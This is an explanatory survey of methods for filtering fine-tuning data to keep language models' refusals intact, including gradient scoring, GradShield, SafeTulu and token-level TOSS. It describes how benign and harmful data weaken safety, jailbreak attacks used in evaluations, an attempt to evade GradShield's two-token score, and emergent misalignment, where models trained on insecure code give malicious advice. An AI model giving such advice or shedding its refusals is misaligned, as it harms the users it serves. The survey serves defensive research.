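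### Benign examples that resemble harmful ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used an early version of this idea in *What’s in Your “Safe” Data?*. They wanted to find the benign examples that do the most damage, so they trained on the examples they selected instead of removing them. They used the loss on harmful answers in place of a safety score. By the same expansion as above, a step on example $z$ lowers the loss on a harmful answer $z'$ by about $\eta\, g(z) \cdot g(z')$, so a large positive product means the benign example makes the harmful answer more likely.

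They took ten requests about illegal activities and averaged the gradients of harmful answers to them ($g_{\text{harm}}$) and of refusals ($g_{\text{safe}}$). Each benign example then gets the score

$$g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of an answer, where a model usually shows whether it will comply. He et al. also rescale the gradients to length 1, because unscaled ones favoured short answers. The method therefore compares only the gradients' directions. In the example above, it would rank the gardening list as more harmful than the compliant answer, even though the list does an eighth of the damage.

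They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring or 100 lowest-scoring examples from each dataset. These are the attack success rates on 520 requests, with GPT-3.5 as judge:

| Reference gradients | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful answers minus refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

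One hundred randomly chosen examples gave 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. When harmful answers were the only reference, the ranking was reversed, and the examples least similar to those answers did the most damage. He et al. suspect confounding factors but don't identify them.

One possible cause is that a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have a lot in common, and the shared part of their gradients outweighs the difference. Suppose $g_{\text{harm}} = (1, 3)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-1, 3)$, where the second coordinate is unrelated to safety. An example with gradient $(0.2, 0.98)$ scores 3.14 against $g_{\text{harm}}$ alone, while one with gradient $(0.9, -0.44)$ scores −0.42, even though the second example goes much further in the unsafe direction. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ from $g_{\text{harm}}$ gives $(2, 0)$, and the scores become 0.4 and 1.8.

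Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic problems. To check whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, and attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. A content filter probably wouldn't remove an example because its answer is a numbered list.

They also scored the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring problems gave an attack success rate of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems and 19.4% for the lowest-scoring ones. Accuracy was between 19% and 21% in all three cases. This suggests that a filter could remove damaging examples with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy was already 18.4% before fine-tuning, so none of the selections had improved it much.

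### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, turn the idea into a defence for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. They start from what such a company would ideally know about an example $x$, which is how much safer the finished model would be without it:

$$H^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{safety after training without } x] - \mathbb{E}[\text{safety after training with } x]$$

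The averages are over random factors such as the order of the data. Computing this directly would mean retraining the model for every example, so they prove an approximation:

$$H^*(x) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}[u(x) \cdot \nabla S] + O(n\eta^2)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the example's gradient after the optimiser has processed it, and $n$ is the number of training steps. The main term is the inner product from before, averaged over the states the model passes through in training.

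The proof compares two training runs that are identical except that one has an extra step on $x$ at a random point. That step changes the safety score by about $-\eta\, u(x) \cdot \nabla S$. Afterwards the two models differ by an amount proportional to $\eta$, so the effect of each later step on the score differs between them by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$. With up to $n$ later steps, these differences add up to the error term.

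The error relative to the main term grows like $n\eta$. The main experiments take about 410 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so $n\eta$ is about 0.04. This suggests the relative error is small, although the constants hidden in the $O$ could be large. The argument also works only if the updates vary smoothly with the parameters, which the theorem doesn't list as an assumption.

As two more shortcuts, the practical score uses only the original model instead of averaging over training, and only one harmful request instead of a whole test set. The choice of request doesn't seem to matter much. Over 500 examples, scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine others.

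The attack success rate has no gradient, because a reply either counts as a refusal or doesn't. Hu and colleagues therefore use a stand-in based on how the reply begins:

$$S = z_{\text{I}} - z_{\text{Sure}}$$

These are the model's raw scores for "I", as in "I cannot help with that", and "Sure", as in "Sure, here is". Under softmax, their difference $S$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" 0.001, then $S = \ln 980 \approx 6.9$. Before fine-tuning, two of the three models tested always ranked "I" as the most likely first token on harmful requests, and the third did so about 85% of the time. During harmful fine-tuning, "Sure" overtook "I" within roughly 10 to 25 steps.

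Because the filter relies on two tokens, an attacker could try to evade it by beginning every harmful answer with "I". Hu and colleagues tested this by adding "I can help with this" to the start of each one. Attack success was 100% without the filter and 7% with it, so the score evidently reflects more than the first word.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune on all the customer's data and test the result. If it is safe enough, stop there.
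2. Otherwise, score every example with the original model.
3. Fit the scores with one bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, put the threshold between its two groups. If not, put it two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Drop the examples above the threshold, fine-tune the original model on the rest and test again.
5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it is safe but does the customer's task badly, raise it. After a fixed number of failures, reject the request.

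GradShield leaves a dataset unchanged if the trained model passes the test, whereas Bach and colleagues' filter discards a fixed share of every batch.

For the main experiments, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The harmful examples were harmful answers to harmful requests, dialogues in which testers had tried to provoke toxic replies, or "identity shift" examples like the obedient-agent ones of Qi and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates on 100 requests, counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success:

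| Defence | Harmful answers | Provoked dialogues | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard as a filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Adding 100 safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

The filter did well in every column and did not make the summaries worse. The identity-shift result is the most impressive because those examples contain little for a content filter to catch. But the abstract's claims that GradShield beats every baseline and keeps attack success below 6% are slightly overstated. Adding safety examples worked better on the provoked dialogues. When half the training data was harmful, attack success was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When 90% was harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds.

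These mixtures are also easier to filter than benign data. The 100 harmful examples come from a different source and look nothing like dialogue summaries, so almost any unusual property might separate them. Large gradients might also separate them, since an aligned model gives harmful answers low probability. Hu and colleagues don't compare GradShield with a filter based on gradient size, or test whether GradShield repairs the damage from a purely benign dataset.

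The scoring pass takes about as long as one epoch of training, which they describe as a 25% overhead on a typical four-epoch job. That figure leaves out the repeated fine-tuning. A contaminated dataset needs four epochs before the first safety test, the equivalent of one for scoring, and nearly four more on the filtered data, for a total of a little over twice the original training time. A clean dataset requires only the safety test beyond the original training.

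### Scoring a million examples

GradShield compares each example with a single reference gradient. Comparing a large dataset with thousands of harmful answers is much harder, because a full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and storing a million of them is impractical. SimpleLoRIF, a method Reddy and colleagues released in October 2026, compresses each gradient first.

In a linear layer, the gradient of the weights is a sum over tokens, and each term is the product of two vectors, one from the layer's input and one from the gradient on its output. Fixed random matrices shrink both vectors to 32 numbers, which turns the layer's gradient into a 32-by-32 matrix. Random shrinking of this kind preserves inner products on average. SimpleLoRIF then keeps only the best approximation of the form $uv^\top$, so 1,024 numbers become 64. The similarity of two examples is

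$$s = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

summed over layers $\ell$. For instance, if $u = (1, 2)$, $v = (3, 0)$ and both $u'$ and $v'$ are $(1, 1)$, then $s = 3 \times 3 = 9$. Writing out the two matrices and multiplying them entry by entry also gives $3 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 9$, but takes more storage and more work.

The method uses only the last four blocks of the network, so the backward pass can stop early. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity computed this way could predict which mathematics problems a model would newly solve after training. The AUC was 0.684, only moderately better than guessing. They also omit a correction for curvature because, they argue, a filter needs only a ranking. But the correction can change the ranking, so omitting it saves time and loses an unknown amount of accuracy.

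The method is fast. It processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, in 61 minutes, using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs.

#### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving malicious advice. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a hard test for a directional filter because the code looks nothing like the bad advice. If their gradients are nevertheless similar, comparing gradient directions reveals a connection that can't be found by comparing content.

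Reddy and colleagues took two models that had already gone through such training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They collected clearly misaligned replies to non-coding questions, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the replies. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one:

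| Model that computes the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it | After it, with the other model's harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The 0.865 for Mistral is strong, while Qwen's 0.604 is only a little better than chance. The first column matters more for a filter, because a developer needs to find the bad data before training on it. At that point the signal was close to chance for Qwen and slightly worse than chance for Mistral. These gradients might help developers trace a problem after it appears, but they wouldn't have prevented it.

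The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so some of the separation could come from familiarity with the code rather than any special link to the harmful replies. Scoring insecure code that the models hadn't trained on would help rule this out.

#### SafeTulu

The main application is SafeTulu, a version of Tulu 3 without the 20% of examples whose gradients best match those of 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues group the unsafe answers into clusters and compare each training example with the nearest cluster, to avoid averaging different kinds of harm together.

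They compared SafeTulu with the full dataset and with three other ways to remove 20%: at random, by the ratings of a Qwen3-8B judge that read each example for unsafe content, and by the method of He and colleagues. They then attacked the trained models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that will make the model comply when added to a harmful request. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

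| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| He and colleagues' filter | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu has the lowest rate for every model. The reduction of "up to 22%" in the abstract is relative. For Qwen, the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, a drop of 10.7 percentage points, or about 22% of the original rate. The relative reductions for the small Llama and OLMo models were 20% and 14%. All of these models still failed on about a third or more of the attacks.

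For the three small models, the smaller dataset doesn't explain the gain, because random removal left attack success about the same or raised it. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, random removal accounts for 2.0 of the 4.7 points. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually over several turns, but its gains there were smaller, at 3 to 7 points. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to the full dataset's.

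Removing more data helped only up to a point. On the small Llama, attack success fell steadily to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filter. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the filter had no damaging examples left to remove and had begun removing ones that support safety. With the judge's ratings, the turning point came earlier, at about 10%.

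They don't report how safe the models were before training on Tulu 3, so it isn't clear how much the full dataset reduced safety or how much of that loss the filter prevented. The choice of reference is also puzzling, because SafeTulu uses only unsafe answers. That setup ranked examples backwards for He and colleagues, yet SafeTulu still beat their two-sided method. The clusters, the much larger reference set or the use of whole answers instead of ten tokens could each explain this, but no experiment separates their effects. A one-sided reference might also explain why the fifth of the data that the filter removed included some plain refusals.

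### Safety references without gradient directions

Other filters use a safety reference but measure something else. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for every training example so that a model trained on the weighted data also fits a set of safe answers. The full version compares an example's loss under two models, one that fits both the fine-tuning data and the safe answers, and one that fits only the fine-tuning data. If the loss is higher under the first model, the example probably conflicts with the safe answers, and SEAL lowers its weight.

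The experiments leave out the comparison model to save memory. The weight then falls in proportion to the loss under the safety-trained model, which makes SEAL a kind of loss-based filter whose scoring model was trained on safe data. SEAL worked well when the fine-tuning data included 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. On benign data, the average win rate over ordinary fine-tuning rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours. In the harmful-answers test of Hu and colleagues, SEAL left attack success at 98%.

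LARF, the activation-based method of Li and colleagues, first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It does this by scaling each layer's parameters up and down by 10% or 20% and counting how often the model refuses. It then scores each example by how much closer its activations at that layer are to those of harmful answers than to those of refusals.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works similarly. It takes the average difference in activations between complying with harmful requests and refusing them, and measures how far a training answer would shift the model along that direction. It measures this shift from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

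Zhang and colleagues compared several of these filters on benign data. They took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the worst-scoring 20% and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had an attack success rate of 11.0% beforehand on the DirectHarm4 test:

| Filter | Alpaca | Dolly | Time to score 10,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 80.5% | – |
| He and colleagues | 52.0% | 71.5% | 3.5 hours |
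| SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% | 40 hours (two GPUs) |
| LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% | 0.17 hours |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% | 0.5 hours |

Some rows of the results for two other models repeat the same numbers, which looks like a copying error, so the Llama-3.1 figures are safer to use. In those figures, the only gradient-based filter in the table did worst. It also took seven times as long as DataShield when timed with Llama-3 on L40 GPUs, though SimpleLoRIF has since removed much of the computation. Even with the best filter, attack success was about three times its original level after training on Alpaca and more than four times after Dolly. Li and colleagues concede that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety.

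Zhang and colleagues also found that the 1,000 Dolly examples DataShield rated most dangerous had much longer answers than the 1,000 it rated safest. Training Llama-3.1 on the dangerous group gave an attack success rate of 84.8%, against 3.3% for the safe group. These results are hard to reconcile with the case for size filters, because Bach and colleagues found that the most damaging examples in the same dataset were those with large gradients, which tend to have very short answers. The training setups and tests differ, so both results could be right, but answer length alone can't predict which examples do harm.

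### Dependence on the reference and the model

Each of these filters needs someone to supply examples of harm, safety or both. A filter given only examples of illegal activities might miss a different kind of harm, such as telling users what they want to hear. Reddy and colleagues used one reference set and acknowledge they didn't test specific behaviours like this. Hu and colleagues assume the safety test is accurate and set aside attacks built to get past it, such as hidden triggers and ciphers.

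The references may not need to cover every kind of harm, however. He and colleagues used ten harmful examples, all about illegal activities, to select benign data, and fine-tuning on that data weakened refusals on many kinds of test requests. Fine-tuning may weaken a general tendency to refuse, in which case examples of one kind of harm are a decent guide to data that weakens refusals for other kinds. This wouldn't help with harms that don't involve refusal.

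Scores also depend on the model that computes them, though they sometimes transfer to other models. SafeTulu's scores came from a small Qwen model and still helped Llama and OLMo, and examples that He and colleagues chose with a 7-billion-parameter Llama also damaged the 13-billion-parameter version. But in the insecure-code test, the Qwen model ranked the examples backwards when the harmful replies came from Mistral. When Hu and colleagues computed the scores with a model that had already trained on harmful data, the filter could no longer separate harmful examples from benign ones, so a developer has to score the data while the model is still well aligned.

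## What these filters remove from language-model data

Bach and colleagues audited the 10,000 Dolly examples that they had sorted by gradient norm, to see what their filter would remove. The norms come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | Small gradients | Moderate gradients | Large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | 1.35 | 3.89 | 16.77 |
| Average loss per token | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5.23 |
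| Average answer length (tokens) | 201.7 | 54.6 | 11.5 |

A loss of 5.23 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 0.5%, compared with about 10% in the moderate group. Classification tasks are heavily over-represented in the large-gradient group, making up 28.6% of it but only 13.3% of the whole dataset. Closed questions, which ask about a supplied passage, are slightly over-represented, at 15.2% of the group and 11.7% of the dataset.

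Bach and colleagues call the large-gradient examples format mismatches because the recorded answers are much shorter than the aligned model's. If they're right, most of these examples are neither errors nor rare cases, since short answers are common in Dolly. But the two categories cover only 43.8% of the group, and they don't break down the rest or count wrong answers. Some of the examples could easily be errors, given how high their loss is.

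The audit also covers only part of what the filter drops. The filter keeps the 20% of each batch with norms closest to the median, so it discards many long, predictable answers too, whose task types the audit does not report.

### Can a format filter be unfair?

Bach and colleagues conclude that there is "no fairness concern" because the filter targets the format of an answer, not its content or anyone's demographics. The audit doesn't support this conclusion, because it measured length, loss and task type on one English dataset but not dialect, topic or any demographic group.

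A filter can respond to nothing but format and still remove much of a group, if that group's examples mostly have the wrong format. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 examples and a filter that drops 60% of short answers and 10% of long ones, whoever wrote them:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream English | 2,000 | 7,800 | 1,980 (20.2%) |
| A dialect | 150 | 50 | 95 (47.5%) |

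At any given length the filter treats the two groups identically, yet it removes nearly half of the dialect examples.

Dialect can also raise the loss directly. African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, has a habitual "be", as in "He be driving". Suppose a ten-token answer has an average loss of 2.0, and dialect grammar lowers the probability of two of its tokens from 0.3 to 0.001. The average loss rises by $2 \times \ln 300 / 10 = 1.14$, to 3.14. In a 100-token answer, the same two tokens would add 0.11, so dialect would raise the average loss most in short answers. The Dolly audit couldn't have detected either effect.

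### What SafeTulu leaves out

SafeTulu's filter compares gradient directions, so it is less likely to favour answers of a particular length. Reddy and colleagues compared the lengths of removed and kept examples in the 11 major subsets of Tulu 3. The removed examples were at least 20% shorter than the kept ones in six subsets, within 5% of their length in four, and 11% longer in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. These differences are much smaller than those in Dolly.

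The filter and the Qwen3-8B judge each removed 20% of Tulu 3, but they took it from different places:

| Subset of Tulu 3 | Removed by gradient filter | Removed by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (problems solved with Python) | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| PersonaMath (invented word problems) | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| OpenMath GSM8K (school word problems) | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| WildChat | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| Aya (multilingual instructions) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
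| WildJailbreak (safety training) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| WildGuardMix (safety training) | 41.0% | 44.3% |

The judge removed almost the same share of all three mathematics subsets, as expected, since it looks for unsafe content and the problems are harmless. The gradient filter removed nearly two and a half times as much of OpenMath GSM8K as of NuminaMath. It also removed about 40% of the two subsets meant to teach safety. Attack success still fell, so the lost refusals can't have been essential to reducing it, but a developer would want to know that the filter removed them.

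Reddy and colleagues compared the words in removed and kept examples within each subset to see what the removed examples had in common. They then calculated how often the filter removed examples with a given feature, relative to the subset's usual removal rate. In NuminaMath, where a model writes Python code and reads the output, the filter removed examples containing a Python error report at 1.71 times the usual rate. Typically, the first attempt in these examples fails, and the model notes the error and continues. In one removed example, the code tries to import the SciPy library, Python reports that no such module exists, and the model writes that the library seems to be unavailable.

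The filter also tended to remove narrative arithmetic, which consists of story problems solved with a series of simple sums. One such problem asks how old a girl will be when the cherry tree she planted blooms. In PersonaMath, the filter removed problems with explicit algebra at 0.70 times the usual rate. In PersonaHub, another subset of invented tasks, it removed requests to "write a Python function" at 1.74 times the usual rate and calculus problems at 0.51 times.

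Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, which would make them worse for safety than elaborate ones. Results from the coding subset CodeAlpaca don't fit this explanation well, because the filter removed high-level discussions of software architecture at 1.75 times the usual rate and answers with runnable code at 0.89 times the usual rate.

The filters also removed English examples at 1.46 times the usual rate in WildChat and 1.73 times in Aya, where English makes up only 6.7% of the data. They removed examples in WildChat's other major languages at 0.26 to 0.65 times the usual rate. This is surprising because earlier research often found that fine-tuning on languages other than English weakens safety. Reddy and colleagues think this may be because Tulu 3 is unusually clean. A simpler possibility is that the unsafe reference answers are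 in English, so English examples share more of their gradient with those answers whether or not the examples do any harm.

They stress that all these patterns are "suggestive rather than established". The analysis is correlational, and many subsets showed no clear pattern.

The failed tool calls matter most for agents, which run code, edit files and often meet errors. Models learn how to recover from errors by training on examples of reading the error message, working out the cause and trying something else. A model that has trained on few such examples might repeat the failed call or proceed as if it had worked. Whether SafeTulu has this effect is unknown, because its capability tests cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and short programs, but not recovery from failed tool calls.

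SafeTulu itself probably lost little useful data this way. The filter usually removed 7.9% of NuminaMath examples, and it removed those with Python errors at 1.71 times that rate, or about 13.5%, so it kept most of them. It removed a smaller share of them than of Tulu 3 as a whole. A developer who read about the pattern and deleted every example with an error message would lose far more.

### Perplexity filters in pretraining

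Filtering by loss is also common in pretraining, where researchers have looked more closely at whose text goes missing. The usual score there is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so both scores rank documents in the same order. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, and a loss of 4.6 is a perplexity of about 100. The loss usually comes from a small separate model rather than the model being trained. This is often an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. A document gets a high perplexity if it looks unlike the text the small model was trained on.

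*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, filters out documents full of scanning errors by dropping those with very low likelihood under a unigram model. Such a model ignores context and scores each word only by how common it is. A word that makes up one in 20 words of ordinary text has a loss of 3.0, and one that appears once in ten million has a loss of 16.1. Garbled words get a high loss, but so do correct technical terms and dialect spellings.

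*Fanar* (2025) describes an Arabic language model whose developers dropped the 5% of text with the highest perplexity in each dataset. They scored the text with a model trained on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Everyday writing in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic differs from it in vocabulary and grammar, so this filter would probably remove a larger share of dialect text than of formal text.

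Many of the best-known findings about biased filters concern methods that don't use loss. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) studied C4, a web dataset that excluded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, and found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American Language. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a copy of GPT-3's quality filter, a classifier that scores text by its resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books. On 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers, the filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

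*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) later tested 16 filters on web pages that a dialect classifier had marked as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages marked as African American Language. Only one filter uses perplexity, which it computes with an n-gram model of Wikipedia. Most of the others are classifiers, and a few use a language model's ratings, so the result is weak evidence about loss-based filtering.

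The dialect labels are also unreliable. Native speakers who checked pages from C4 found features of African American Language in only 31% of the pages that the classifier gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter test used pages from a different web collection with probabilities of at least 0.8. If those pages were similar, part of the gap may come from filters correctly rejecting junk.

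Filters can also differ in which group they remove more often. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of named people in web text before and after seven filters, none of which uses loss. One word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. The quality filters remove far more text than the word lists and remove men at a higher rate, although Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that women are the most affected.

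*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study for judging loss-based filters because it compares a perplexity filter with a classifier also trained on Wikipedia. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify each site's topic and its creator's occupation and location, and scored another page from the same site. Across 50 topics, the perplexity filter's average scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with the classifier's, but 0.86 with those of an English-detection tool.

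Lucy and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with each filter. The perplexity filter removed 24% of pages from women's fashion sites, 23% from online shops and 20% from furniture and jewellery sites. The classifier removed 22% from cleaning services and 20% from sites about homes. Among occupations, jewellery designers, lighting designers and fashion designers lost the most to the perplexity filter, while wedding planners and home inspectors lost the most to the classifier. So a classifier's bias does not reliably predict that of a loss-based filter, even when both learned from the same kind of text.

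Some of these removals look reasonable. Lucy and colleagues read samples from the topics that lost the most and found many lists of product names and specifications, from pages that had probably relied on pictures. Every filter also favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, whose polished writing the researchers had expected filters to prefer. But pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower under all five model-based quality filters, including the perplexity filter.

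These results don't apply directly to filters for fine-tuning data. An n-gram model trained on Wikipedia assigns high loss to product lists, and an aligned chat model assigns high loss to one-word answers. In both cases the loss partly reflects the scoring model's training data, and the only way to find out whose examples the filter excludes is to count them.

### Dropping tokens instead of examples

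Deleting a whole example is wasteful if only a few of its tokens do the damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, propose a method called TOSS that drops individual tokens. It starts by fine-tuning two reference models from the same aligned model, one on harmful answers and one on useful answers. Each token $y$ in the training data then gets the score

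$$s(y) = -\ln p_{\text{useful}}(y) + \ln p_{\text{harmful}}(y) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(y)}{p_{\text{useful}}(y)}$$

which is its loss under the useful model minus its loss under the harmful one. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and ignores the loss on the top 10%. A dropped token stays in the text, so the model still reads it when predicting later tokens, but doesn't learn to produce it.

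Suppose an answer begins with "Sure", a token with a probability of 0.5 under the harmful model and 0.02 under the useful one. The token's score is $\ln 25 = 3.2$, so TOSS will probably drop it. A rare chemical name with a probability of 0.001 under both models scores zero. An ordinary loss filter would count that name against the example because the name's loss is 6.9. Comparing the two models' losses cancels out whatever makes a token hard for both to predict, which should protect many rare but harmless words.

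Li, Liu and colleagues tested TOSS on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each filtered Llama-3-8B model's answers with those of a model that had trained on everything. These are the win rates, where 50% is a tie:

| Test | Random tokens dropped | SEAL (whole examples dropped) | TOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 65.0% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Harmful requests (Anthropic HH) | 52.5% | 58.2% | 88.8% |
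| Ordinary requests (SlimOrca) | 48.0% | 57.4% | 68.4% |

TOSS, which keeps the useful part of a suspect example, did better than SEAL on both safety and ordinary requests. But a high win rate doesn't mean the model is safe. In another test, the training data included harmful examples about privacy, a subject missing from the harmful model's training. TOSS won 90.8% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, yet the model still complied with 53.0% of the requests, down from 87.6%.

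TOSS's safety advantage over SEAL nearly disappeared on benign data. Li, Liu and colleagues built a dataset with no openly harmful content. It included "identity shift" examples and some of the benign examples that He and colleagues had found to weaken safety. TOSS won 55.8% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, and SEAL won 55.6%. The gap was larger on ordinary requests, where TOSS won 60.6% and SEAL won 52.4%. The main benefit of filtering by token in benign fine-tuning therefore seems to be a more useful model.

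The method also depends on the quality of the harmful reference model. With Llama-2, the HEx-PHI win rate was about 70% when the reference model had trained on 1,300 harmful examples and 56.0% when it had trained on 1,000. With 500 examples, the win rate was 43.8%, worse than with no filter. Retraining the reference model twice, each time adding the most suspicious examples from the customer's data, brought all three win rates to about 74%.

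Token selection can't save much of a very short answer. If the whole answer is "Canberra" and TOSS drops that word, nothing remains to learn from. TOSS could also penalise a style of writing. If the harmful reference answers are more casual than the useful ones, casual wording will be more probable under the harmful model and get higher scores, even in a harmless answer.

### An audit by subgroup

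A developer can check for these problems before relying on a filter. The audit needs group labels, a few extra training runs and a test set for each group:

1. Run the filter and save everything it discards. If it works batch by batch, record every decision.
2. Label all the examples by language, dialect, topic, source, task type and answer length, and mark those with a failed tool call. Ask people who know each dialect to check a sample of its labels.
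3. Calculate the share of each group that the filter removes and divide it by the overall share. Repeat this separately for short, medium and long answers.
4. Train one model on all the data, one on the filtered data and one on a random sample of the same size as the filtered data. Use at least three random seeds for each.
5. Measure accuracy and attack success separately for each group, on test questions that the filter hasn't touched.
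6. Put back the discarded examples from the group that lost the most accuracy, remove the same number of other examples at random, and train and test again.

In the invented dialect dataset, the filter removes 47.5% of the dialect examples and 20.75% of all examples, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio is 1.0 among short answers and also among long ones, so answer length explains why the filter disadvantages dialect speakers. The developer could fix the problem by applying the filter separately to short and long answers, without identifying anyone's dialect.

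Removal rates are hard to estimate precisely for small groups. With 200 examples in a group, a removal rate of 47.5% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and with 20 examples the margin is about 22. Measuring changes in accuracy takes even more data, since a developer needs about 290 test questions from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. A general test would contain far too few questions from a rare group, so each group that matters needs its own test.

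The random sample in step 4 separates the effect of the filter from the effect of having less data. Step 6 shows whether the removed examples were worth their risk. If accuracy recovers and attack success stays low, the developer can exempt that group from the filter. If attack success rises too, the developer has to weigh the accuracy gained against the added risk.

Reddy and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for failed tool calls: remove only the NuminaMath examples with Python errors, retrain, and see whether attack success falls. For an agent, the developer should also deliberately break some tool calls and count how many tasks the model still completes. Reddy and colleagues have released SafeTulu with a tool for filtering chosen subsets of Tulu 3, so other researchers could start on this work without computing new gradients.

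## Whether gradient size explains the safety gain

Dropping high-gradient examples made models safer in the tests that Bach and colleagues ran, but those examples differ from the rest in several ways. Their gradients are large and may also point towards the model's pretrained behaviour. Their answers tend to be short, and the aligned model gives those answers a low probability, so learning them changes the model more. Any of these differences could explain the safety gain, and the right remedy depends on which one does. If gradient size causes the harm, a developer could shrink the large gradients and keep the examples. If direction causes it, a filter needs examples of harmful behaviour to compare against. Longer answers might fix a length problem, and a lower learning rate might be enough if the problem is that the model changes too much.

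### Gradient clipping and the Adam optimiser

Clipping looks like a direct test of size, since it shortens large gradients without discarding any data. Bach and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B. Their ordinary fine-tuning already clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0, and they lowered the limit to 0.5 and then to 0.1:

| Method | Attack success | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 1.0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 36.7% | 59.1% |
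| Clipping at 0.5 | 31.2% | 59.4% |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 32.4% | 58.9% |
| Gradient filter | 10.2% | 60.9% |

The paper concludes that the particular examples cause the damage, not the size of their gradients. But the experiments used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which makes the test much weaker than it looks.

Adam doesn't take steps in proportion to the gradient. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

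$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

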